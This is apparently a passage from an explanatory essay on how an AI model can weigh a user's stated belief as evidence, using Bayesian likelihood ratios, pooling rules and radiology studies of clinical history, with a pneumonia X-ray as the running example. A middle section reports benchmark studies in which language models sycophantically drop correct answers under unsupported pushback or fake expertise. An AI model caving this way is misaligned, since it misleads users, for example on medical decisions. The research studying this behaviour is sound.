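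Merdes and colleagues also leave a mathematical problem unresolved. Suppose a speaker makes two separate reports of pneumonia, and an unreliable speaker would guess afresh each time. With ρ and *a* at 50%, a hearer who considers both reports together gets a ratio of 5. A hearer who updates after the first report, then treats the new probability of pneumonia and her new trust in the speaker as independent when updating on the second, gets 6.6. She overcounts the evidence because the first report links the speaker's reliability to the diagnosis, since the patient must have pneumonia if the speaker is reliable. Updating this way also makes the result depend on the order in which reports arrive.

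Considering all the reports together avoids both errors. But Merdes and colleagues argue that the hearer then never really uses what she has learned about the speaker to weigh the next report, and that her first guess about his reliability keeps too much influence. They conclude that neither procedure is fully adequate as a standard for treating testimony.

An AI model should probably be cautious about trusting users more because they agree with it, or less because they don't. In these simulations, a sensible fixed level of trust did about as well as adjusting trust this way, and knowing what the speaker has seen or how often they have been right should help more.

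### Trust by default or from a track record

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much a hearer needs to know about a speaker before believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, such as a friend's record of telling the truth, and that those reasons can't rest only on what other people say. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to.

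Reductionists worry that their opponents allow gullibility. If no positive reason is necessary, a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger just because nothing counts against the blog. Non-reductionists reply that requiring positive reasons would exclude too many justified beliefs. A three-year-old has had little chance to check whether her parents tell the truth, and a traveller knows almost nothing about the stranger who gives him directions, yet both seem justified in believing what they hear. Some philosophers take a middle position, such as requiring positive reasons from adults but not from young children.

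Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree less when the hearer has contrary evidence. Both accept that a belief based on testimony can lose its justification if the hearer has reason to think the claim is false or the speaker unreliable, unless something else counters that reason. On the reductionist view, the speaker's good track record may then not be enough to justify the belief. On the non-reductionist view, the hearer can no longer trust the speaker by default and needs something to overcome the contrary evidence, which could be the speaker's track record. An AI model that has looked at the X-ray and put the chance of pneumonia at 30% already has some contrary evidence, so on either view it can't simply accept the user's opinion.

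An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry applies this default mainly to simple exchanges about things a speaker can easily know, such as the time or the way to a petrol station. The default does not extend in the same way to self-serving or controversial claims, and it covers flat assertions, not hedged ones. A user who says "I think it is pneumonia" is hedging about something that is hard to know. "My daughter is six" is much closer to the simple exchanges, and an AI model can normally believe it.

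Much of this debate is about when a hearer may fully believe something, whereas the AI model only has to adjust a probability. In the terms used here, the two sides disagree about what ρ's starting value should be and what can justify it. Contrary evidence doesn't cancel the user's statement, because the 30% probability to which the model applies the likelihood ratio already takes that evidence into account.

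Philosophers disagree about whether an expert's word should replace the hearer's own reasons or be added to them. If a doctor has examined a patient but has not seen the X-ray, and the model has, replacing the model's reasons with the doctor's would discard the evidence from the X-ray.

### Claimed expertise and motive

A user may write, "I'm a doctor, I've examined her, and I think it is pneumonia." The AI model usually can't check any of this, but it can consider who would write those words if the patient didn't have pneumonia. Some would be mistaken doctors, and others would be people pretending to be doctors to get the model to agree.

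Suppose that nine in ten people who write this way really are doctors, who state the belief 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The tenth is an impostor who would state it either way. The combined rates are then 82% and 28%, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2.9 and the estimate rises to 56% instead of 63%. The impostors make more than a third of the false statements. If half the group were impostors, the ratio would be 1.5 and the estimate 39%. So a claim of expertise that the model can't verify may still deserve considerable weight, depending on how many people have a reason to fake it. More people will have a reason if saying "I'm a doctor" also gets them something that the model would otherwise refuse.

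A job title alone is weak evidence of expertise because it is easy to type. Details can strengthen the evidence if impostors would seldom supply them. For example, a user who describes the sounds heard at the base of a patient's right lung gives the model a new fact and some evidence that the user examined the patient.

Motives matter for the same reason. Patients who want a sick note might say they have pneumonia in 90% of cases where they have it and 75% of cases where they don't. The ratio is 1.2, so the statement barely changes the estimate. Patients who badly want to fly tomorrow might admit to thinking they have pneumonia in 40% of cases where they have it and only 5% of cases where they don't. Their hit rate is lower, but their ratio is 8, so the statement raises an estimate of 30% to 77%. If they don't say it, the estimate falls only to 21%, because they would often keep quiet even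 if they had pneumonia.

A speaker with a motive can also lean towards one answer without always giving it. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science has published a formal model of such a speaker, who says "yes" too often but sometimes says "no". The speaker's "yes" is weaker evidence the more often they would say it when the correct answer is no.

People sometimes treat a biased speaker's word as evidence for the opposite. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in an earlier paper with the same title as their 2018 study, asked 91 people to rate how convincing various claims were, before and after learning who made them. On a scale from 0 to 10, belief rose by an average of 1.9 points when the source was reliable, such as a nurse discussing a cough remedy. It fell by an average of 0.7 points when the source was unreliable, such as a used-car seller discussing a car or an oven salesperson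 on commission.

A fall in confidence is justified only if the speaker makes the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. A salesperson who praises every oven has a ratio of 1, so his praise should leave the buyer's opinion unchanged. If he praises the worst ovens most because they are the hardest to sell, the ratio is below 1. The unreliable sources also included a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who had no obvious reason to get the temperature systematically wrong. The averages don't show which sources caused the fall, but at least some of the distrust may have been excessive.

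### When nobody knows how reliable the speaker is

Nobody knows ρ or *a* in a real conversation, so the AI model has to guess them, and the formulas can make that guess look precise. But the model can check how much the guess matters. The table shows what happens to the 30% estimate for a wide range of values.

| Probability that the speaker is reliable (ρ) | Unreliable speakers say it 20% of the time | 50% of the time | 80% of the time |
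|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| 30% | 57% | 44% | 40% |
| 50% | 72% | 56% | 49% |
| 70% | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% | 84% |

The answer can range from 33% to 95%, so a model with no information about the speaker can't justify a precise figure. But it often has enough information to rule out most of the table. A user who has shown no sign of medical knowledge and described no examination probably belongs near the top of the table. Moving from 30% to 90% on that user's word would be deference under any plausible values.

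The advice may also be the same across the whole range. For the woman who is leaving tomorrow for a place with no hospital, the threshold for seeing a doctor was 10%, and every figure in the table is above it, so the model can advise her without deciding how far to trust her opinion. For the man with a threshold of 50%, the opinion changes the advice if its ratio exceeds 2.33. If unreliable speakers would say "pneumonia" half the time, the ratio exceeds 2.33 when ρ is above 40%. The model then only has to judge whether ρ is above 40%, which is easier than choosing an exact number.

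The model can also calculate an answer when it is unsure about ρ. Suppose the speaker's ρ is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and *a* is 50% in both cases. For a single statement, the model can use the average ρ, 50%, which gives a 56% probability of pneumonia. Averaging the two answers in the table, 34% and 89%, would give about 62%, which is too high. When the prior is only 30%, the less reliable speaker is more likely to say "pneumonia", so the statement makes that kind of speaker more probable.

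A model that changes its answer by the same amount for the examining doctor and the guessing patient is giving the wrong weight to at least one of them, and we can tell this without knowing either speaker's exact rates.

The model can also narrow the range by asking, "Have you examined her, and what did you find?" The answer is more testimony, but it may contain facts that the model can weigh separately. A model can't learn a stranger's hit rate from one conversation, but a company could estimate hit and false-alarm rates for different kinds of user by comparing what they said with later diagnoses. It would need to follow up patients both with and without pneumonia, because records of confirmed cases alone would give only the hit rate.

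## When a stated belief adds nothing new

A speaker who is always right can still tell the hearer nothing new. Suppose the user correctly reads out a blood test result that the model already used to estimate a 30% chance of pneumonia. The estimate should stay at 30% because it already includes the result. Given that result, the user would read out the same words with or without pneumonia, so the likelihood ratio of her statement is 1. A statement's likelihood ratio therefore depends on what the hearer already knows.

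The relative who repeats the model's own words is an equally simple case. More often, the user's evidence only partly overlaps with the model's, and the model has to count the new part without counting the shared part twice.

### Multiplying two people's odds

Suppose this time the doctor, who has examined the patient but hasn't seen the X-ray, puts the chance of pneumonia at 80%. The model has seen only the X-ray and puts it at 30%. Averaging the two would give 55%. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) propose multiplying the two odds instead, a rule they call upco, after the paper's title (a credence is the probability someone gives to a claim).

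combined odds = first person's odds × second person's odds

The model's odds are 3 to 7 and the doctor's are 4 to 1, so multiplying them gives combined odds of 12 to 7, or 63%. This matches the earlier result, where her bare opinion had a likelihood ratio of 4, because upco uses the speaker's odds as the likelihood ratio of her statement.

Easwaran and colleagues show that upco gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the speaker's reports follow a simple pattern. A report of 80% must be four times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, a report of 90% nine times as probable, and so on. A report of 50% is then no evidence. Upco also gives the same result whatever order the reports arrive in. Suppose someone who is 30% confident in a claim meets one person who is 50% confident and another who is 80% confident. If she averages her confidence with each person's in turn, she ends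 at 60% if she meets the less confident person first and 52.5% if she meets the more confident person first. With upco she ends at 63% in either order.

The combined probability can also be higher than either person's, which Easwaran and colleagues call synergy. In an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident that a drug dose is correct, and an equally qualified colleague who worked it out separately is 96% confident. Averaging the two figures would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, even though her colleague agrees with her. Upco raises it above 99.8%, because it is very unlikely that both doctors have misjudged the dose.

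### Removing what both people already knew

Plain multiplication treats the doctor as if she had started from 50%. Suppose instead that she and the model both started from a base rate of 40%, because 40% of patients like this one have pneumonia. The base rate is then part of her 80% and part of the model's 30%, so multiplying counts it twice. Dividing by its odds once, 2 to 3, removes the extra copy:

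combined odds = (3/7 × 4) ÷ (2/3) = 18/7

That is 72%, which is higher than 63% because the doctor's examination must have been stronger evidence than it first seemed. Moving from 40% to 80% takes a likelihood ratio of 6, compared with 4 for moving from 50% to 80%.

Easwaran and colleagues use the term "break-even point" for the report that should leave the hearer's estimate unchanged. Here it is 40%, but it can be higher for a speaker who tends to overestimate, such as a fan predicting whether her team will win. It may also be higher for some doctors, since the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' survey tended to greatly overestimate the chance of pneumonia. If a doctor says 80% for everyone with certain symptoms, and the model's 30% estimate already accounts for those symptoms, her report should not change the estimate.

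Now suppose the doctor's 80% comes only from the same X-ray. Multiplying is wrong here because it counts that X-ray twice. If she, like the model, had read the image as 30%, the formula would give 22%, as if there were two reassuring X-rays. There is only one, so the estimate should stay close to 30%.

Her 80% is still evidence that the model may have misread the image. For disagreements like this, Easwaran and colleagues suggest combining both parties' views about how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a correct reading of this image would put the chance of pneumonia at either 20% or 90%. The model's 30% then implies a one-in-seven chance that 90% is correct, and the doctor's 80% implies a six-in-seven chance. Multiplying the corresponding odds (1:6 and 6:1) makes the two readings equally likely, so the estimate becomes 55%, which happens to equal the simple average of 30%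 and 80%. If ten more doctors independently read the image as she did, the estimate would approach 90% but never pass it, because the image can't support more than that.

If the doctor has seen the X-ray and also examined the patient, her 80% estimate already reflects all the evidence the model has. As long as she read the image competently, the model should adopt her estimate.

| What the doctor's 80% is based on | The model's new estimate |
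|---|---|
| An examination, without the X-ray | 72% |
| An examination and the same X-ray | 80% |
| The same X-ray alone | About 55%, if the image supports either 20% or 90% |
| Symptoms the model already knows, for which she always says 80% | 30% |

The doctor reports the same number in every row, so the model needs to know what she based it on. Asking whether she has seen the X-ray would help as much as asking whether she has examined the patient.

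A second opinion based on the same evidence sometimes deserves full weight. In another of Christensen's examples, friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. Both have seen the same bill, but each could have made a separate arithmetic mistake. Easwaran and colleagues conclude that multiplying is right here, because the bill fully determines the answer and the friends' errors are independent.

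### When multiplying fails

*Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) builds on a result by Franz Dietrich to show when upco adds the speaker's evidence to the hearer's, even though the hearer never learns what that evidence was. Suppose two friends want to know how biased a coin is. Each starts out thinking every possible bias equally likely, then tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15. If they use upco, multiplying the probabilities they now give to each possible bias, they get exactly the same result as if they had pooled their tosses and seen 20 heads in 40. Averaging those probabilities instead gives a curve with two peaks, one for each friend's result.

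This works because one friend's tosses are independent of the other's once the coin's bias is fixed, and because the friends agree on how probable any result is for a given bias. If the speaker had started with unequal probabilities, the hearer would have to know them and divide them out, as with the 40% base rate. But if the friends shared only their probabilities that the next toss will be heads, multiplying would give the wrong answer, because both figures depend on the coin's unknown bias, which the result of one toss doesn't reveal.

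The X-ray and the examination have a similar problem. Extensive pneumonia is easier both to see on an image and to hear through a stethoscope, so the two are related even among patients who all have pneumonia. If the model sees a large shadow and the doctor hears loud crackles, they are partly detecting the same thing, and multiplying the two overstates the evidence for pneumonia. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists make this mistake too, treating an AI system's prediction as independent of what they saw themselves.

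The main criticism of upco is that it handles this kind of dependence badly. Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving a dependent speaker less weight by raising her odds to a power below 1. If the model raised the likelihood ratio from the doctor's examination to the power of one half, the ratio would fall from 6 to about 2.4, and the estimate would be 51% instead of 72%. But Easwaran and colleagues give no general method for choosing the power, and do not settle whether any simple formula could deal with dependence.

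A formula that uses only the two probabilities can't solve the problem. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine someone who is 70% confident, based on a poll, that most voters favour a party. This person then meets a rational person who is 80% confident. If the second person has seen the same poll and some others, the first should move to 80%. If the second has seen entirely different polls, the first should go above 80%, and multiplying would give about 90%.

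Two people's opinions can stop being independent once they talk to each other. In one of Easwaran and colleagues' examples, two people who are each 60% confident compare views, and both move to 69%. A third person, who is 80% confident, then hears from both. If she multiplies the odds from all three figures, she reaches 95%, but she should reach only 90%, because each 69% already includes both original opinions. A model could make the same mistake by treating "My husband and I both think it is pneumonia" as two independent opinions.

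### Which of a user's beliefs are news to a model

Language models are trained on a large share of what people have published, so on many public questions they already have most of the evidence a user is likely to have. Someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds probably got the idea from the same culture that produced the training text, which contains the belief many times, along with the corrections. Learning that one more person holds the belief shows only that it is common, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same goes for textbook medicine, famous historical dates and well-known arguments about politics.

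A user is more likely to have new evidence about things nobody has published. The doctor has listened to the patient's chest. A nurse may know that four other people in the patient's care home developed pneumonia this week, which raises the probability of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. A pharmacist may know that a manufacturer recalled an antibiotic yesterday, after the model's training ended. The patient may know that the shadow on his lung is an old scar that appears on all his X-rays, which should lower the probability of pneumonia. If the model can search the web, it may confirm the recall, but it still depends on the doctor for what she heard.

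Similar statements can differ greatly in how much new information they give a model. If a user says "Amoxicillin doesn't work for pneumonia," the model can judge that general claim from published research. But "Amoxicillin didn't work for me last time" describes the user's own case, which the model can't learn about any other way. The model should normally accept this report, though the treatment could have failed for reasons other than the drug.

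A belief about a public matter can still be useful if the model's own knowledge is poor. A fact may have appeared only once or twice in the training data, and the model may recall it badly. If a local historian corrects a date in the life of an obscure composer, she may be relying on a book that was in the training data, but she is unlikely to make the same mistake as the model. Her correction is much like the second calculation of the restaurant bill. A correction to Mozart's date of birth would deserve far less weight. Specialists also know things they rarely write down, such as which faults a particular type of scanner produces.

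Users can also unknowingly base a belief on evidence the model already has. Someone who writes "I've looked into this and I think it is pneumonia" may have asked another chatbot, which was trained on much of the same text and may share the model's mistakes. The user is honest and has done some research, but their belief may add little new evidence.

### When the user repeats the belief or disagrees

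Suppose the model answers the doctor's first message with an estimate of 63%, and she writes, "I still think so." If she would say this whether or not the patient had pneumonia, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 63%. A model that applied the ratio from her first statement every time she repeated it would raise its estimate from 30% to 63%, then 87%, then 96%, after hearing the same opinion three times.

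Persistence is evidence only if people who are right persist more often than people who are wrong. Suppose the doctor listens to the patient's chest again, and doctors in her position stand by their view 80% of the time if the patient has pneumonia and 40% of the time if not (these figures are invented). She is then twice as likely to say "I still think so" if the patient has pneumonia, so hearing it raises the estimate from 63% to 77%. If she withdraws her opinion, the estimate falls to 36%. The frightened patient might repeat himself just as often, but he has checked nothing, and frightened people tend to repeat themselves whether or not they are ill.

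A user's disagreement can also be a sign that the model has made a mistake. Suppose a user rejects the model's answer to a yes-or-no question. The user is right about 70% of the time on questions like this, and their mistakes are independent of the model's. If the model was 95% confident, it should still be 89% confident. If it was only 60% confident, its confidence should fall to 39% and it should change its answer. So the same objection from the same person may justify changing one answer but not another.

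A model can often check the disputed point, which is better than only adjusting its confidence. The user's objection is a reason to recalculate a sum or look again at part of an image. But if the model reaches the same conclusion, it shouldn't become much more confident, because a model that misread an image once may well misread it again.

### How models respond to unsupported challenges

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions from seven sets, and a simulated user then challenged each answer without giving a reason. On average, over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

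Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its initial answers were right, so out of 1,000 answers it would change roughly 92 right ones and 35 wrong ones. Its accuracy would fall even if it corrected all 35 wrong ones.

Laban and colleagues challenged every answer, right or wrong, so a challenge had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Outside the experiment, people probably challenge wrong answers more often, so a model should give a challenge some weight. But if a model choosing between two options is as accurate as GPT-4 was on average, switching is justified only if people challenge wrong answers more than seven times as often as right ones.

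The wording also mattered. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. When the user said "I don't think so" and claimed a PhD in linguistics, accuracy fell by only 18 points, which suggests that the models were responding more to the disagreement than to who was disagreeing.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared how models react to advice with what Bayes' rule prescribes. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city and recorded its confidence. They then told it that another language model, trained on the same data, had chosen one of the answers, and how accurate that adviser was. The researchers made up the adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy.

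With two options, a model should switch only if its confidence in its own answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Google's Gemma 3 12B switched far more readily than that when the researchers hid its first answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

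An adviser who is right 50% of the time on such questions is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma usually changed an answer it had 70% confidence in when such an adviser disagreed. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule supported, and agreeing advice about 1.1 times as far. This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of Gemma's, although both had trained on the same data, according to the prompt. If the two models tended to make the same mistakes, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, and even Gemma's response to agreeing advice may have been too large.

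Gemma changed its answers too rarely when its first answer was visible. Given opposing advice, it changed 39% of its answers, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even though this gave it no new evidence. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma was in effect counting its own answer twice, as it would have if a user had repeated that answer back.

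These experiments used advice from another model, and advice from a human user might have a different effect. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) builds on earlier findings that models often give way when a user challenges them in a follow-up message, but pick the better of two answers more reliably when they see both together. A model facing pushback might therefore do better to compare its own answer with the user's afresh, side by side.

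SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, challenges models' answers to mathematical and medical questions with rebuttals of increasing strength. The weakest only contradicts the model, and stronger ones add a claim of expertise, then a justification, then a made-up citation. SycEval calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive", but counts both as sycophancy.

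*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and examined its responses to the strongest rebuttals. The grading model that the researchers considered more capable marked 40 of the 400 answers as having changed between right and wrong. The researchers checked the 20 of these that their own method did not count as sycophantic. Nine were valid corrections, and in the other 11 GPT-5.6-Luna had kept a correct answer that the grader misread.

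Even a progressive change, from a wrong answer to the right one, can be unwarranted. In the version of SycEval that *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses, the rebuttal includes invented support whether the answer it proposes is right or wrong. Because that support is worthless, a model has good reason to change only if it checks the proposed answer and finds it correct. Such checks are often possible in mathematics.

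Pulipaka and colleagues also built their own test, in which a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to the model's replies. In one example, a team leader believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A verified message in which the colleague admits this is a reason for the model to agree, while "I need you to take my side" is not. The researchers tested eight recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On average, the models gave in to pressure without new evidence in 33% of the sycophancy scenarios, with a range of 14% to 46% across models. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers generated two candidates for each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed only one, they kept the one it failed.

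A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first cut the average to 5%. With or without that prompt, every model updated whenever the user produced real evidence, so there was no sign of the resistance to correction that Ma and colleagues found in small models. But because no model ever failed this test, it can't show whether the prompt made them slightly more reluctant to change their answers. The evidence was also more clear-cut than a doctor's "I think it is pneumonia".

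## What patient history does to radiologists' readings

Radiologists may have to weigh another doctor's opinion against an image, much as an AI model may have to weigh a user's belief against other evidence. A doctor who orders an X-ray fills in a request form, which may list the patient's symptoms, name a suspected diagnosis or ask a question. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested how this clinical history changes what radiologists report, usually by having them read the same images with and without it.

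### The same images, read twice

In the usual study design, radiologists read a set of images knowing at most each patient's age and sex. Weeks or months later, when they have probably forgotten the images, they read the same images again with each patient's history. The researchers know from other tests which patients had the disease, so they can score both readings. The radiologists and the images are the same both times, so a consistent difference between the readings probably comes from the history.

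A researcher can test an AI model in the same way, by showing it an X-ray, then the same X-ray in a new conversation with the user's opinion added. The researcher doesn't have to wait several months between readings, because the model doesn't remember the first conversation. The researcher can also repeat each reading hundreds of times to measure how much the model's answers vary by chance. Radiologists' answers vary too, but the variation is harder to measure because no radiologist will read the same image hundreds of times.

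The order of the two readings can distort the result. In *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation*, Song, Song and colleagues (1992) always had their readers start without the history. A second look at an image may reveal something new with or without the history, so any gain from looking twice would be mistaken for an effect of the history. In *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs*, Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992) avoided this problem by giving the history for half of the images in the first session and for the other half six months later, so any benefit of a second look was shared between the two conditions.

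*Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* (Test, Shah and colleagues, 2012) describes a study very close to the running example. Six radiologists read 110 chest X-rays of children with suspected pneumonia, first without the history and six months later with it. The researchers measured agreement between readings with the kappa statistic, which is 0 when readings agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The history made little difference to most findings, including the dense cloudy patches typical of bacterial pneumonia. Agreement on air bronchograms, which are airways that stand out against cloudy lung, rose from 0.32 to 0.53. But for one radiologist, agreement on a vaguer kind of shadowing fell from 1.0 to 0.21.

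However, patient history can make readers agree more without making them more accurate. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography* (2025), readers examined X-rays of the joints at the base of the spine, then looked again knowing that the patients had spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for the right joint and from 0.61 to 0.86 for the left. They would probably have agreed more even if the diagnosis had been wrong, because they had all received the same information. Similarly, two AI models may agree after hearing the same user's opinion even if that opinion is wrong.

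### How much history helps

Three reviews have collected the studies that measured accuracy. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, found 16 papers in which the same readers read the same tests twice. History improved accuracy overall and did not significantly reduce it in any paper. In some, the readers found more disease without raising more false alarms, so they weren't just calling more tests positive. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies and also concluded that history improves accuracy overall, although two of the studies found no change.

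Yapp and colleagues (2022) reviewed 22 studies. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, radiologists did better with the patient's history in 15 of them, about the same in six and worse in one.

The reviews cover much of the same research, so their three results are not independent. Counting studies also gives a tiny study as much weight as a large one, though a tiny study can easily miss a real effect. Castillo and colleagues rated the quality of each study out of nine, and the median score was four.

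The size of the gain varies a lot. Song and colleagues had three pairs of trainees and one pair of qualified radiologists read the X-rays of 109 patients, about half of them normal. The average AUC rose from 0.75 without the history to 0.84 with it. *Paired receiver operating characteristic curves* (McNeil, 1983) found a smaller gain, from 0.944 to 0.977, when four readers received full neurological histories for 89 head scans. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990), whose study Castillo's group includes, found that the history made no significant difference when five readers read 247 chest X-rays. *Machine Learning Applied to Pre-Operative Computed-Tomography-Based Radiomic Features* (2024) found no significant gain from clinical data when three experienced radiologists tried to tell benign from malignant tumours of the womb on CT scans.

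*The influence of clinical information on the accuracy of diagnostic mammography* (Houssami, Irwig and colleagues, 2004) used a larger sample, of 240 women with breast cancer and 240 of the same ages without it. All had gone to a clinic because of breast symptoms. Two radiologists read the mammograms first without clinical information, and then again knowing the type and site of each woman's symptoms. With this information, one radiologist found 11 more cancers and raised four more false alarms. The other found four more cancers and raised three fewer false alarms. Each radiologist's overall accuracy rose by only about 2%.

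History seems to help readers more when they get less from the image. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (Schön, Sinzig and colleagues, 2022), three radiologists looked for tumours on the CT scans of 84 patients. Knowing the history raised accuracy from 70% to 86% for a trainee with one year's experience, and from 85% to 92% for a radiologist with 15 years' experience. *Clinical history and visual assessment of diagnostic tests in radiology* (Chilcote, 1990) describes a similar difference between orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists. Both found more fractures when they knew the history, but the surgeons depended on it much more. Likewise, an AI model that is poor at reading X-rays should give more weight to what a well-informed user tells it.

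The same history can also move two readers in opposite directions. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (2025), three experts re-read the X-rays of 75 children after receiving limited clinical information. Their overall sensitivity rose from 39% to 50% and their specificity from 88% to 97%. One reader had been diagnosing tuberculosis too freely, and that reader's specificity rose from 76% to 94% while sensitivity fell from 57% to 50%. Another had been missing most cases, and that reader's sensitivity rose from 33% to 57%. Counting only how often readers diagnosed tuberculosis would have largely hidden these improvements.

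Patients' own accounts can also help. A patient who can't tell pneumonia from a heavy cold may still know exactly where the pain is. In a study by Doshi and colleagues (2017), summarised by Castillo's group, two radiologists re-read 100 abdominal scans after seeing questionnaires in which the patients described their symptoms, past surgery and where it hurt. One radiologist identified the cause of the pain in seven more cases than before, and the other in four more.

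### Real histories and constructed ones

Ten of the 16 papers Loy and Irwig reviewed used patients' actual histories, and six used plausible but invented ones. The actual histories improved accuracy less than the invented ones.

One likely reason is that researchers tend to write histories that fit the image. As an invented example, suppose a constructed history points towards pneumonia for 95% of patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. Its likelihood ratio is 19, which would raise an estimated 30% probability of pneumonia to 89%. If a real history points towards pneumonia for 65% of patients who have it and 35% of those who don't, its ratio is about 1.9, which would raise the same estimate to 44%. Even a radiologist who used both histories perfectly would gain much less from the real one.

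Real request forms are often incomplete too. Lacson and colleagues (2018), another study in Castillo's review, compared the requests for 315 scans with notes by the patients' doctors. In 43% of cases, something missing or inconsistent in the request could have affected the radiologist's interpretation.

Studies of real requests have a different weakness, because what doctors write depends on the patient. Mullins and colleagues (2002) found that radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT when the request mentioned a possible stroke and 38% when it didn't. But these were different patients, and doctors may mention stroke when the signs are obvious. Strokes with obvious signs may also be easier to see on a scan.

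Like the constructed histories, the evidence messages in Ma and colleagues' tests of AI models always support the right answer. Real users' messages would probably help less, and a model trained only on messages that support the right answer might learn to trust users too much.

A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that the radiologist has read the image better. If the doctor's "I think it is pneumonia" has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, a radiologist who never looked at the images and just repeated that opinion would have an AUC of 0.80, higher than the 0.75 that Song's readers achieved from images alone. A radiologist who started at 0.75 and combined the images perfectly with the doctor's opinion would reach about 0.88, if the two sources were independent and the evidence from the images followed the usual bell curves. This is why *New methods give better estimates of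 changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) warns that simple comparisons can make history look helpful even when it has made the radiologist's reading worse.

### When the history points the wrong way

Doubilet and Herman (1981) gave radiologists chest X-rays with subtle abnormalities, accompanied by either an unrelated history or one that hinted at the abnormality. Castillo and colleagues report that the hint raised the share of abnormalities the radiologists found from 38% to 84%. But the radiologists also made nine false-positive reports, all of which the history had suggested. The study used only seven X-rays, so the exact percentages mean little.

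Real requests sometimes mislead radiologists too. In *The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists* (Leslie, Jones and Goddard, 2000), radiologists interpreted the scans of 50 consecutive patients before and after seeing the request, and changed 19 of their reports. The researchers could follow up 15 of the changed reports, and found that ten had become more accurate and five less. In three of those five cases, the request contained wrong information.

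The best-known study of misleading history is Elmore's *The Impact of Clinical History on Mammographic Interpretations* (1997). She and her colleagues asked ten radiologists to read the mammograms of 100 women twice, five months apart. Eighteen of the women had breast cancer. The radiologists had the histories of half the women at the first reading and of the other half at the second. The researchers called a history "alerting" if it mentioned breast symptoms or a family history of breast cancer.

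Overall diagnostic accuracy did not change, but the radiologists' recommendations did. They recommended more follow-up tests for women without cancer who had alerting histories, and fewer for women with cancer who had non-alerting histories. Elmore described the effect much more strongly in a University of Washington press release, saying that radiologists were "much less accurate" when they knew the history.

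The abstract doesn't support that. Both reported harms occurred in women whose histories were misleading, so any use of the history would make the reading worse. The same shift should have helped women with cancer whose histories were alerting, and some women without cancer whose histories were not. Since overall accuracy stayed the same, the gains and losses probably came close to cancelling out. That is a disappointing result, but not a large loss of accuracy.

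Elmore's team also showed the radiologists five of the cases a third time, with a false history chosen to mislead them. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their earlier diagnosis to fit the false history, and one changed a recommendation about biopsy. These changes made the readings worse but were not necessarily unreasonable, because request forms are usually accurate and the radiologists could not have known that these were false. Whether they changed their readings too much depends on how informative such histories normally are.

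Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993), in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, found an effect that is harder to defend. Four radiologists read children's chest X-rays with a history of either "bronchiolitis", an infection of the small airways, or "well child". The researchers gave the wrong history for half of the images that were hard to classify. When a borderline normal image came with a history of bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported more signs of the disease and were more confident in their diagnosis. Calling a sick child well had no significant effect on the number of signs they reported on borderline images of bronchiolitis.

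A history of bronchiolitis is a good reason to think the child has bronchiolitis. It can even justify reading a doubtful shadow as a sign of the disease, because such signs are more common in children who have it. But the doctor who receives the report will probably take the signs as new evidence from the image. If the radiologist saw them only because the doctor had mentioned bronchiolitis, the doctor will count her own suspicion twice. An AI model could cause the same error by telling a user who suspects pneumonia that the X-ray shows "patchy shadowing at the left base", when it would have called the image clear if the user hadn't mentioned pneumonia.

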